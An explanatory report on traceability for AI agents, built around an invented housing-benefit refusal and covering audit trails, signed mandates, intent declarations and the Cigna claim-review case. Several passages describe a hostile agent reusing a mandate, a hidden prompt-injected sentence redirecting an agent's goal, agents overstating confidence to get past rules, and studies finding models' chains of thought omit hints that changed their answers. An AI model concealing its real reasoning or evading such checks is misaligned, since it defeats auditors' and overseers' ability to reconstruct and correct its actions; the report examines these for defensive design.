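# Traceability mechanisms for complex AI systems: recording intentions, reasons, system state and delegated authority

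## What records must show before a decision can be reconstructed

Traceability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to work out afterwards how a system came to produce an output or take an action, and on whose authority. It depends on records that people and software make along the way, such as a statement of the system's purpose, a list of what it did, a copy of the data it read and evidence of who gave it permission. Engineers use these records to find faults, and auditors and regulators use them to check whether an organisation followed its rules. A person who has lost a benefit or a loan may need them to show that the decision was wrong.

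Good records are harder to make when the system is an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as querying a database or sending a message. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It may pass part of the work to another agent, and then the records of a single decision are spread across several places.

### A refused housing benefit

This invented case is the example throughout. A caseworker at a housing office gives a housing benefit application to agent A, which prepares recommendations. Agent A asks agent B, which has access to a payroll database, to check the applicant's income. Agent B reads the income for the wrong month, when the applicant earned more. Agent A finds the figure over the limit and recommends refusal. The caseworker approves the recommendation after 40 seconds. In month three the office replaces the AI model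 the agents run on. In month eight the applicant appeals.

By then the caseworker may well have forgotten the file, and the model that produced the recommendation is out of service, so the appeal body has to work from whatever records the office kept. Suppose those records are an ordinary log of inputs and outputs, showing the application, the recommendation, the caseworker's approval, and the time of each.

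| What the appeal body needs to know | What the log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the office wanted the system to do | Nothing | The rules for the agents, including which month's income counts |
| What reasons anyone gave for the refusal | Agent A's text: income over the limit | The caseworker's own reasons, and any evidence that agent A's text matches what produced the recommendation |
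| What the system had in front of it | The application form | Agent B's query, the payroll entry that came back, the model version and its instructions |
| Who authorised each step | The caseworker's approval | Who allowed agent A to call on agent B, and agent B to read payroll data |
| Whether the record is trustworthy | Nothing | Any means of detecting a later edit or deletion |

The applicant can use a payslip to show that the income figure was wrong, but not how the error occurred. The payroll database may have held a bad entry. Agent A may have asked for the wrong month, or it may have asked for the right one while agent B looked up another. Or agent B may have returned the correct figure and agent A misread it. All of these faults leave the same entries in the log, but responsibility could lie with the employer who filed the payroll data, the supplier of either agent, or the office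 that configured both. The applicant might win on the payslip alone, but the office would still not know whether the same fault had affected other applicants.

The 40 seconds are just as ambiguous. A reader can calculate them from two timestamps in the log, but can't tell from those what the caseworker saw. If the screen showed the payroll month next to the application month, the caseworker missed a visible error. If it showed only a recommendation and a button, a careful person could have spent ten minutes on it without finding the error.

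### Logs, traces, provenance and audit trails

A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes as it runs. The housing case probably has one for each agent, one for the payroll database and one for the caseworker's software. A trace is the linked record of the steps that one request caused. It would connect the application to agent A's request, agent B's query, the figure that came back, the recommendation and the approval, and leave out the hundreds of other applications in the same logs.

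Provenance is where a piece of data or output came from and what happened to it on the way. The income figure went from the employer to an entry in the payroll database, then through agent B's reply into the recommendation. The legal and computing scholars Singh, Cobbe and Norval apply the idea to whole decisions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the recommendation system of the social network X, describes their "decision provenance" as tracing the inputs to a decision, its nature and its knock-on effects across connected components. Singh, Cobbe and Norval contrast it with approaches that inspect only the algorithm. Inspecting agent A's model would probably reveal no fault here, because agent A reasoned correctly from a wrong number.

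An audit trail is a record of actions, actors, times and context, kept so that others can examine it later. This purpose distinguishes it from a debugging log, where a developer can leave out whatever seems obvious and delete the file after a few weeks. An audit trail has to make sense to an outsider who was not there and has no reason to trust the organization that kept it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) makes a similar distinction for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that acts on its user's files and messages. If OpenClaw sends the wrong message or modifies the wrong file, the record should let someone determine which context the agent used, which step introduced the problem and how the outcome followed.

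Provenance is easy to lose. In an interview for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant described colleagues who copied AI-generated content into their workflows with no traceable source, and called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" at his organisation. This is one person's account, but ordinary copying is enough to cause the problem. If the caseworker pastes agent A's text into the refusal letter, the letter has no link to the run that produced the text, however good the agents' logs are.

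An appeal body needs more than a complete trace to decide whether a refusal was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) starts from the definitions in technical standards. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard for software processes, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. The American standards institute NIST asks for the ability to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf a system takes them, here called the principal. Both definitions concern links, and a complete set of links would connect the refusal to an entry for the wrong month. Somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence justified the refusal.

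### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with the rules and assign responsibility for a breach. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing means reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

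The distinction matters because the three happen at different times. The appeal body conducts its audit in month eight, but whether it can succeed depends on what the office arranged to record before the caseworker opened the file. If no system stored a query, the appeal body cannot recover it later, however diligent it is.

Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five questions that an auditor must be able to answer from the record:

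1. What happened? The record has to contain the actions that matter under the rules, such as database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents, in enough detail to be useful. A log entry that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data fails this test. In the housing case it would show that agent B consulted the payroll database and not which month it read.
2. In what context? The paper gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent tried again with modified content and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the query and the final email cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the check.
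3. Did the system comply with the rules? Sometimes the answer is neither yes nor no, because the record lacks a field that the rule depends on.
4. Who was responsible? If agent A delegates a task to agent B and the log contains only agent B's call to an outside service, the auditor can see which component acted last and not where the task came from.
5. Is the evidence trustworthy? A record that anyone could have changed silently weakens the answers to the other four questions.

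They maintain that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, given how they define accountability, but other definitions are looser. A tribunal could hold the housing office liable because the office made the decision, and order it to pay, without learning what agent B did. But the tribunal could not then say who or what caused the error, or whether the office has since fixed it.

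Good evidence does not produce accountability by itself. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian write that accountability also requires identifiable actors, a mechanism, such as a regulator or court, through which others can question them, and the possibility of consequences. Records support all three, but even a perfect audit trail would leave the applicant no better off if no appeal body had the power to read it.

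Nian and colleagues argue that five is the right number because other candidates either reduce to these five or, like privacy, constrain how evidence is collected. They present the argument as informal, and they have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system. They also reduce interpretability largely to how detailed the record of actions is, which seems inadequate for a case like the housing appeal. A record could contain every query, reply and approval but no reasons, because nobody wrote any down. Their framework fits rules that a machine can check, such as requiring approval before an agent uses a certain tool. To judge whether a refusal was reasonable, the appeal body also needs stated reasons.

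### How traceability became a principle

Relying on evidence after the event is an older idea than AI agents. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), a review of definitions of accountability across several disciplines, credits Weitzner and colleagues with a landmark version in computer science. Systems usually protected personal data by keeping unauthorised people out. Weitzner's group proposed building systems that make leaks easy to trace and leaving the existing legal system to punish those responsible, much as it does in other areas.

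In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and five co-authors pointed out that computers now approve loans, select taxpayers for audit and grant or deny visas, while the tools of legal oversight date from a time when people made these decisions. A court can ask an official what they intended, but it is unclear what that question would mean for software. Instead of intent, Kroll and colleagues looked at procedural regularity, which the summary on The Living Library describes as making decisions "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They also showed that techniques from computer science can demonstrate compliance without disclosing key attributes of the decision or how the system reached it. A housing office, for example, could in principle prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone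 without disclosing other people's files. However, a bad rule would meet this standard if the office announced it and applied it consistently.

By 2021 traceability had become a regular item in policy documents. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends investing in it for high-stakes systems, and applies it to operation and user behaviour as well as development and testing, and to forensic analysis where a criminal investigation requires it. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll collected the ways in which AI principles from around the world use the term, derived software requirements from them, and found that practitioners' existing tools did not fully meet those requirements. His main addition was that records should establish how a system's makers created it and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. In the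 housing case, that would include the office's decision to let an agent consult payroll data.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) extend record-keeping further into the organisation. They start from administrative law, under which courts review how public bodies reach their decisions, and want automated decisions to be open to the same kind of review. Several of their examples come from welfare and housing. In their account, the process runs from the commissioning of a system to the investigation of its results, and includes what people do as well as what software does. Records should therefore cover more than inputs and outputs, and capture what actually occurs, which may differ from what the design documents describe. For example, a procedure may call for careful human review when the caseload leaves only 40 seconds for it.

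They also warn that too much recording makes a decision harder to reconstruct. Eight months of undifferentiated system messages would give the appeal body more to read without helping it understand what happened. Someone has to decide in advance which facts a later reviewer will need. Lawmakers have since made some of those decisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

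### Why agents are harder to reconstruct than fixed software

If the housing office had used a conventional program, the program would take the income for the month before the application, compare it with a limit and print a result. An investigator with the right version of the code and the original data could follow these steps by hand, even if the program had logged little. Conventional software has complications too, such as databases that change after the decision, but its code shows the possible steps.

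An agent has no such list. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most agents follow, in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts through a tool, updates its memory with the result and begins again. Unlike traditional automation, an agent can put together new sequences of actions and change tactics as it runs. Agent A's code need not specify that it will consult agent B about this application, or how many times. The sequence exists only in the run, so if nothing recorded the run, an investigator cannot derive the sequence from the software afterwards.

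According to Al-Refai and colleagues, errors can also accumulate over successive rounds of the loop, and a minor error in one agent's output spreads as it passes to other agents. Agent B got one month wrong, and the caseworker received a confident recommendation based on that error, with correct arithmetic. An investigator who starts from the refusal has to go back through steps that each look sound to find the faulty one, and those steps may involve models, tools, stored memory and people in different organisations.

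A list of steps may not show how they depended on one another because, as Nian and colleagues observe, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. For example, if agent A had both the application form and agent B's figure, an investigator can only infer from the order of events that A used the figure.

One advantage of agents is that they affect the world through tool calls, so software placed between the model and its tools can record each call with its arguments and result. If the office had installed such software, the appeal body would find the month that agent B requested in a single entry. But it could determine that the month was wrong only if someone had also recorded which month the office wanted.

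## Declaring what the system is meant to do

The housing office could have recorded which month counts in a public statement of what the system is for, in the standing instructions that agent A receives with every application, or in a mandate. A mandate records what a principal has authorised an agent to do, and within what limits. It is the most specific of the three, since it covers one task and may expire within the hour, while a purpose statement covers every application and may stay in force for years. Narrower declarations are easier to compare actions with, but somebody has to write many more of them.

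### Purpose statements and public registers

The European Union's AI Act ties many of its duties to a system's "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, so the housing office's supplier would write the purpose, perhaps as "Helps caseworkers assess eligibility for housing benefit". The appeal body could use that description to check that the office had not used a chatbot meant for general enquiries to recommend refusals. The description would not include which month's income counts, because the office sets that rule.

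The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard puts its questions to the public body that uses the tool. The first tier of a record is a short summary for the general public of what the tool does and why the body uses it. The second tier asks for more:

- who owns the tool and answers for it
- why the body chose it and which alternatives it considered
- how the output enters the decision, what people do with it, and how someone can appeal
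- which model and data the tool uses
- which risks the body has assessed

An entry for the housing office would have to describe the caseworker's review. The appeal body could then compare that description with the 40 seconds.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they start using an automated decision system. It covers the reasons for automation, the type of decision, the people affected, the data, and the steps the department has taken to reduce the risks. The answers produce a score and an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, for example on human involvement. Departments have to publish the result, but they score themselves.

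Public bodies have been slow to fill these registers. The British standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. The requirement does not cover local councils, which administer housing benefit in Britain. Much less evidence exists on how fully public bodies complete the records they publish. Counting completed fields would not show how informative they are, because a field about human review can contain either a careful account of what caseworkers do or a sentence from the supplier's brochure.

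### Standing instructions and their versions

Standing instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the software places before every request to the model. They can contain the office's actual rules, but rules written in ordinary language are easy to get wrong. Suppose the office told its agents to use the applicant's "most recent monthly income". On the day of the query, the latest payroll entry might be for the month before the application, for an earlier month if the employer files late, or for a later one if the office has a backlog. An agent could follow the instruction and still use the wrong month's income.

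The appeal body therefore needs the exact wording that applied on the day. Offices can change a prompt in minutes and may do so often. If this office corrected the sentence in month two and kept only the current text, the appeal body would read a clear instruction in month eight and conclude that the agent had disobeyed it. Each version needs a number, date, author and reason for the change, and the log of each run has to record which version the agent received. The supplier may also have added instructions that the office has never seen.

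Precise wording also makes an intention easier to check. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* contrasts "be financially responsible" with a rule that lets an agent recommend spending only while the organisation has at least six months of money left, and otherwise sends the decision to the chief financial officer. A program can check the six-month limit. Haryanto's proposal, which nobody has yet tested, combines such limits with a goal in ordinary language, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date and a named person who takes over when a case falls outside the limits. The agent can read all of this but cannot create, change or revoke it.

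### From a request to a stored result

For software to check such limits, developers need a permission format that can express them. OAuth, the common standard for giving one application limited access to another, traditionally uses short labels such as "read payroll", which would allow access to every month's payroll. RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), adds a structured request in which each item has a type and can list the permitted actions, the kinds of data and any other fields that the type defines. A payment request can specify the amount and the recipient. A payroll request could specify the month if whoever runs the payroll database has defined a field for it. The server must refuse types it does not recognise.

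The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds the user's signed approval. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and who will not be there when it does. The process runs as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts a mandate.
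2. **Approval.** A "trusted surface" shows the draft to the user, who confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved.
3. **Signature.** The software behind that screen signs the mandate digitally, so that others can detect a change to it. The mandate is now "open": it contains the limits, normally an expiry time, and a key that ties it to this agent, but no particular purchase.
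4. **Action.** The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs a description of it. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate containing a hash of that description, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if the data change.
5. **Comparison.** The merchant's software checks the signatures and evaluates the purchase against every limit. A limit it does not recognise counts as a failure.
6. **Result.** The merchant returns a signed receipt showing success or an error. After a success, the agent stores the open mandate, the closed mandate and the receipt together.

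A sample open mandate in AP2's *Agent Authorization* permits the purchase of one pair of gold trainers from one shop and expires after an hour. A second mandate covers the payment, so the payment companies can check the amount without seeing what the user bought. If the user is present to approve the final purchase directly, no open mandate is needed.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires all checks to run in deterministic code. Yet it relies on the agent to obey the rule against presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, which is meant to stop it from using one approval for several purchases. If the mandate allowed several shops, a hostile agent could present it to two of them, and both would find it valid. A later party in the transaction, such as the payment network, would have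 to detect the duplicate.

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the receipts match the mandates. Under AP2, the contents then count as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The specification does not cover how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator obtains them. A housing office that used the design would have to decide both itself, since its appeals may arrive eight months later.

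Mastercard has a related framework called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords, says that AP2 defines how agents, merchants, wallets and payment providers coordinate around a user's authorisation, and that Verifiable Intent represents that authorisation as evidence.

### Testing two actions in the housing case

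AP2 allows new types of mandate and new limits, but so far it defines them only for payments. The mandate below is invented and follows AP2's structure. The applicant applied in March 2026, so February's income counts. The office issues the mandate directly to agent B because AP2 does not yet cover one agent passing a mandate to another.

```json
{
  "type": "housing.income_check.open.1",
  "approved_by": "caseworker 17, for the housing office",
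  "agent_key": "public key of agent B",
  "expires": "2026-03-20T17:00",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payroll.operation", "allowed": ["read"]},
    {"type": "payroll.person", "allowed": ["applicant 4471"]},
    {"type": "payroll.month", "allowed": ["2026-02"]}
  ]
}
```

Agent B first asks to read the applicant's payroll entry for February. The operation, the person and the month are all on the lists, so the payroll database releases the figure and returns a signed receipt marked "success".

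Agent B then requests January. The operation and the person pass the check again, but the month does not, so the database refuses and returns an error, which would be "invalid_mandate" in AP2. If the database did not recognize the limit "payroll.month", it would have had to refuse both requests with a different error, "unresolved_constraint". Refusing requests because of an unrecognized limit is inconvenient, but it prevents a database from ignoring a limit that matters.

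The check works only if the mandate is correct. In AP2 the agent drafts the mandate. If agent B had put January in the draft and the caseworker had approved it at their usual speed, the database would have released January's income and refused February's. The record would then show that a person had authorised the wrong month, which would at least identify where the error began, but not whether that person had noticed it.

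### When the agent declares its own intention

A principal gives an agent a mandate. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a declaration in the other direction, which the agent would submit before every action. The declaration names the requested action, the goal it serves and the basis for choosing it, such as a fixed rule, an instruction or the agent's own inference. It also includes a confidence score between 0 and 1 and an assessment of whether a person should decide.

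A separate component signs the declaration and stores it in a log before checking whether the rules permit the action. After the action, it compares what the agent declared with what the system executed. In an example from Sato's May revision, an agent tries to make a payment, which is refused under the rules. The agent tries again, explains that the amount exceeds what it may pay alone and asks for a person. That person approves, the third attempt succeeds, and the executed payment matches the declaration. The log holds nine entries for the three attempts, including the refusal and the reason for the retry.

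In Sato's scheme, however, the software only compares two action names, character by character. If agent B declared that it would read a payroll record, the names would match whichever month's record it read. To catch a read of the wrong month, the developers would have to put the month into the action's name or write a separate rule about it.

The signed entry fixes what the agent declared and when, so nobody can invent a better explanation afterwards, but it does not make the explanation true. Sato therefore claims too much in arguing that this kind of record settles what reconstruction from ordinary logs cannot: "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not." Elsewhere in the draft, Sato concedes that a compromised agent may submit a declaration that misrepresents its reasoning. Even an agent with no hostile purpose may generate a plausible goal that had little to do with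 what produced the action. Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, has the same problem. An auditor should treat the declaration as a claim by the agent and test it against what the agent did.

The confidence score has a similar weakness. The June revision of Sato's draft calls for a warning when, over at least ten declarations, refusals and referrals to a person exceed 40% of the number made with high confidence. This could expose an agent that exaggerates its confidence to get past the rules. It would not have exposed agent B, whose query was for the wrong month but was permitted, because a permission check doesn't test whether an allowed action is correct.

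These documents differ a good deal in standing:

| Document | What it records | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9396 | Detailed limits in a request for access | Published on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |
| AP2 | The user's approval of a purchase or its limits | Version 0.2, now with the FIDO Alliance for further work |
| Verifiable Intent | Evidence of the user's authorisation | Also with the FIDO Alliance for further work |
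| Sato | The agent's own declaration before each action | Individual draft, revision 05 of 30 June 2026, which expires on 30 December |

The FIDO Alliance describes the contributions from Google and Mastercard as an initial foundation for its specifications. Neither is a finished FIDO standard, and PYMNTS reported in *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* that a working group will review and develop them further. AP2's vocabulary has also changed. According to FARIGATE, whose software checks these mandates, version 0.1 used the terms Intent, Cart and Payment mandates, while version 0.2 uses open and closed mandates.

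Sato's draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and "Standards Track" on its first page means only that the author hopes the IETF will make it a standard. The same caution applies to the *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a September draft that is not tied to payments and would give every agent a mandate, a set of constraints and a period of validity. An office could borrow ideas from either draft, but it should not claim to comply with a standard.

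### Committing to a rule without publishing it

An office may have good reason to keep a rule private, for example because applicants could evade a fraud check if they knew how it worked. It could still write the rule down and lock it away, but an outsider would have to take its word that the paper in the drawer was the original. *Accountable Algorithms*, the article by Kroll and colleagues, proposes a cryptographic commitment instead. The office picks a long random number *r* and computes

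*c* = *H*(rule, *r*)

where *H* is a hash function. It publishes *c* before it decides any cases and keeps the rule and *r* to itself. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from *c*, and the office cannot feasibly find a different rule that gives the same *c*.

An income limit might be one of a few thousand round figures, so without the random number *r*, anyone could hash them all and see which one matched. AP2 guards against the same attack by requiring the merchant to use a signature method that includes randomness. Otherwise, somebody could try to identify a purchase from the hash that payment companies receive by hashing likely purchases.

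If the applicant appeals, the office can show the rule and *r* to a court, which recomputes *c*. The office can instead keep both secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The office would prove that the rule it committed to gives outcome *y* for an applicant with data *x*. Formally, the statement is that the office knows a rule *f* and a number *r* such that *H*(*f*, *r*) = *c* and *f*(*x*) = *y*.

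The proof covers only the step from *x* to *y*, so if *x* contains January's income, the office can produce a valid proof of a wrong refusal. The office could also commit to several rules and later reveal whichever suits it, unless a court or regulator holds the one commitment that counts. The method also suits a short formula much better than an agent. The office could commit to the agent's instructions and model version, but proving that a large language model produced a particular text takes far more computation than proving that one number exceeds another.

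### Vague words, missing limits and changing goals

Another example in AP2's documentation asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but it can check "close" only if the word is first turned into a list of seats or sections. If the merchant is unsure what would satisfy the user, it can require the user to come back and confirm. This is sensible for concert tickets, but a housing office that sent every unclear case back to a caseworker would lose much of the time it hoped to save. It would also be tempted to accept vaguer mandates that raised fewer questions.

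Limits that nobody thought to state are harder to deal with. The person who wants the shoes may care about the size, the colour and whether the shop accepts returns, but mention only the price. The agent can then buy the wrong size within the terms of the mandate, and every check will pass. A signature makes the user's position worse, because under AP2 the mandate is meant to serve as evidence for merchants in disputes. It shows what the user approved, which may be less than what they wanted. Offices can add a limit after each mistake, much as they would amend a paper form, but this does not help the first applicant affected.

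A goal may also change halfway through a task. Suppose the applicant phones to correct the date of the application, so that January becomes the right month. The mandate for February is now wrong, and the database will refuse the correct query until the caseworker approves a new mandate. Haryanto's design goes further by linking each recommendation to the evidence behind it. When the evidence changes, the recommendation loses its approval until the agent has worked it out again. That would protect the applicant from a decision based on the old date, provided somebody entered the correction as evidence and not just as a note in the file.

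An attacker can also change the declared goal. Sato considers software that derives the goal from a request in ordinary language, where an attacker has hidden a sentence asking for access to another system. That sentence could become part of the declaration, and the agent would then stay within a goal that its principal never chose. Sato proposes rejecting goals outside a predefined set and having a person acknowledge the declared goal before work begins. Rejection is automatic, but acknowledgment depends on the same kind of approval that took 40 seconds in the housing case.

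### Blocking an action or auditing it later

Keeping all these records takes effort, and one could argue that the office should put that effort into stopping bad actions instead. An audit in month eight comes too late for an applicant who needed housing in month one. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a specification for banking, takes this view and holds that the protocol should make it impossible for an agent to act without verifiable authority. BIAN also wants fixed limits that hold even when a human gives a dangerous instruction. These limits are useful because a person can genuinely sign a request that is a bad idea.

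Nian and colleagues think the choice is partly a false one, because only a check that runs just before an action can both observe the live action and create protected evidence of it. To refuse the January query, the payroll database has to compare the requested month with the permitted one, and it can store both. They report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checks of this kind that keep tamper-evident records, far less than the seconds a language model may need to respond.

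But Nian and colleagues also find that existing tools for blocking actions do not typically support checking compliance later. A database can enforce the limit and log only "request allowed". For an auditor to check the housing case later, the database would have to store the month requested, the limit it applied and the mandate that the limit came from.

Haryanto's text requires the system to record each decision before showing the result to anyone, but the paper's pseudocode shows the result first and writes the log entry afterwards. If the system crashed between the two steps, a caseworker could act on a recommendation that left no record. Sato avoids this by making the signed entry a condition for going ahead.

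The case for blocking is strongest when someone can state the limit in advance and the action is hard to undo. The month of the payroll query is easy to state in advance, so it would be careless to leave checking it to an appeal. However, no list of permitted values can settle whether the refusal was reasonable. If the office had forgotten to state the month, the database would have allowed the January query, and its record of that query might be the only place where the appeal body could find the mistake.

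## Recording the reasons for a decision

Suppose the caseworker had typed "income over the limit" when approving the refusal. The file would then contain the same reason from both the caseworker and agent A, but an appeal body could test the caseworker's version much more thoroughly. It could call the caseworker, ask what was on the screen and why it seemed convincing, and compare the answer with the file. Asking agent A about the refusal would only produce new text, even if the old model were still running, because a model does not retain the computation behind an earlier output. Human and machine reasons therefore need to be recorded and tested differently.

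### What to record about a human review

A tick in a box marked "reviewed" shows only that somebody clicked. A useful record also preserves what the reviewer had to go on. If the housing office had kept one, it might have looked like this (the amounts are invented, like the rest of the case):

| What to record | Entry in the housing case | What the appeal body can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Application form; payroll reply marked "January" | Whether the file already contained the answer |
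| What the AI selected or summarised | "Monthly income €1,900, limit €1,600" | Whether the summary left out something important, here the month |
| What the reviewer saw | The summary; payroll reply not opened | Whether the error was visible |
| What the reviewer accepted or overrode | Recommendation accepted unchanged | Whether the reviewer changed anything |
| Reason in the reviewer's own words | "Agree" | Whether the reviewer formed a view |
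| Time taken | 40 seconds | Whether there was time to read the evidence |

Software can fill in every row except the reason by logging which documents the caseworker opens and saving the page as it appeared. Ordinary logs tend to leave out the summary and the screen, but both matter because agent A's output determines what the caseworker reads first. In this version of the case, the caseworker could have found the error only by opening a document that the summary gave them no reason to open.

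Written reasons take the most staff time to record. If a caseworker handles 60 applications a day and spends two minutes explaining each decision, the office loses two hours of casework a day. The office could offer a menu of standard reasons instead, but then the reasons would not be in the caseworker's own words. If it required a reason only when the caseworker overrides the AI, agreeing would be easier than overriding, and every refusal that follows the AI would lack a human reason. Requiring a reason for every refusal would be better, since those are the decisions people appeal. Even then, caseworkers might use the same sentence in 300 files, and an appeal body would notice only if it could compare them.

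Agreement also means little if the reviewer would have got into trouble for disagreeing. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (HEALTH CARE un-covered), a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. This is a commentator's account of a case still in court, but it suggests that reviewers' own targets should be kept with the records of their reviews.

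### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

In many American states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared the treatment on each claim with the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. Former employees said that doctors then signed off on refusals of the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

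Cigna sent one patient a letter refusing to pay $350 for a vitamin D test because it was "not medically necessary". A medical director had signed the letter, so the record indicated that a doctor had considered the case. An outside reviewer later found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

The timing came from internal spreadsheets that, as ProPublica explained in a follow-up, tracked how fast the doctors worked. Cigna had made them to manage its staff, but they were better evidence about the reviews than the signed letters. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, and nobody can open and read 300,000 patient files in that time. The average does not show how long any one claim was on a screen, and one former doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence of how a claim was reviewed, because the reviewer may have left the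 file open without reading it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them. In a longer statement, Cigna wrote that it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient had received treatment, and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way. It described PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, and said that medical directors review the claims where the codes do not match. The 94% is not relevant to the timing, since the 1.2 seconds is an average for refused claims. Cigna did not give a different figure for the time in this statement or in the four objections it sent to ProPublica after publication.

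Patients sued, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), allowed part of the case to continue. The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it made no finding about how the doctors worked. The patients alleged that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system, but the court held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the patients' claims had broken the federal law on employee benefit plans, and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

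The order also shows how a missing record can count against the person it concerns. Three of the six patients lost their claims about the use of PxDx because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for them. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of their own. The officer may well have been right, but Cigna both kept the records and explained what their absence meant.

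No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the court's schedule set the trial for November 2027. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million.

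### Why a model's stated reason may not be the cause

A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train models largely to produce correct answers and text that people find helpful, which does not ensure that an explanation describes the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" when it does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

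In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on this, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions and proceeded as follows:

1. They put a question to the model without a hint.
2. They put the same question again with a hint that pointed to one option. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that an expert favoured the option. Others looked like an improperly obtained answer.
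3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint.
4. They counted how many chains of thought in those cases mentioned the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Only the hint differed between the two questions, so it very probably changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the rates as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more reliable. In another part of the study, training made models rely on hints more often, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

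Something similar could happen in the housing case. An earlier caseworker might have left a note in the file reading "probably another refusal". The note could change the recommendation even if agent A's explanation covered only income.

Both models Anthropic tested date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most of them newer. His 41,832 runs used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the lowest-scoring model and 89.9% for the highest. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. So when the housing office replaced its model in month three, it could not assume that the old and new models' explanations were equally reliable.

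These percentages are less exact than they look because someone has to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint or merely repeats it. In an earlier comparison by Young, three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

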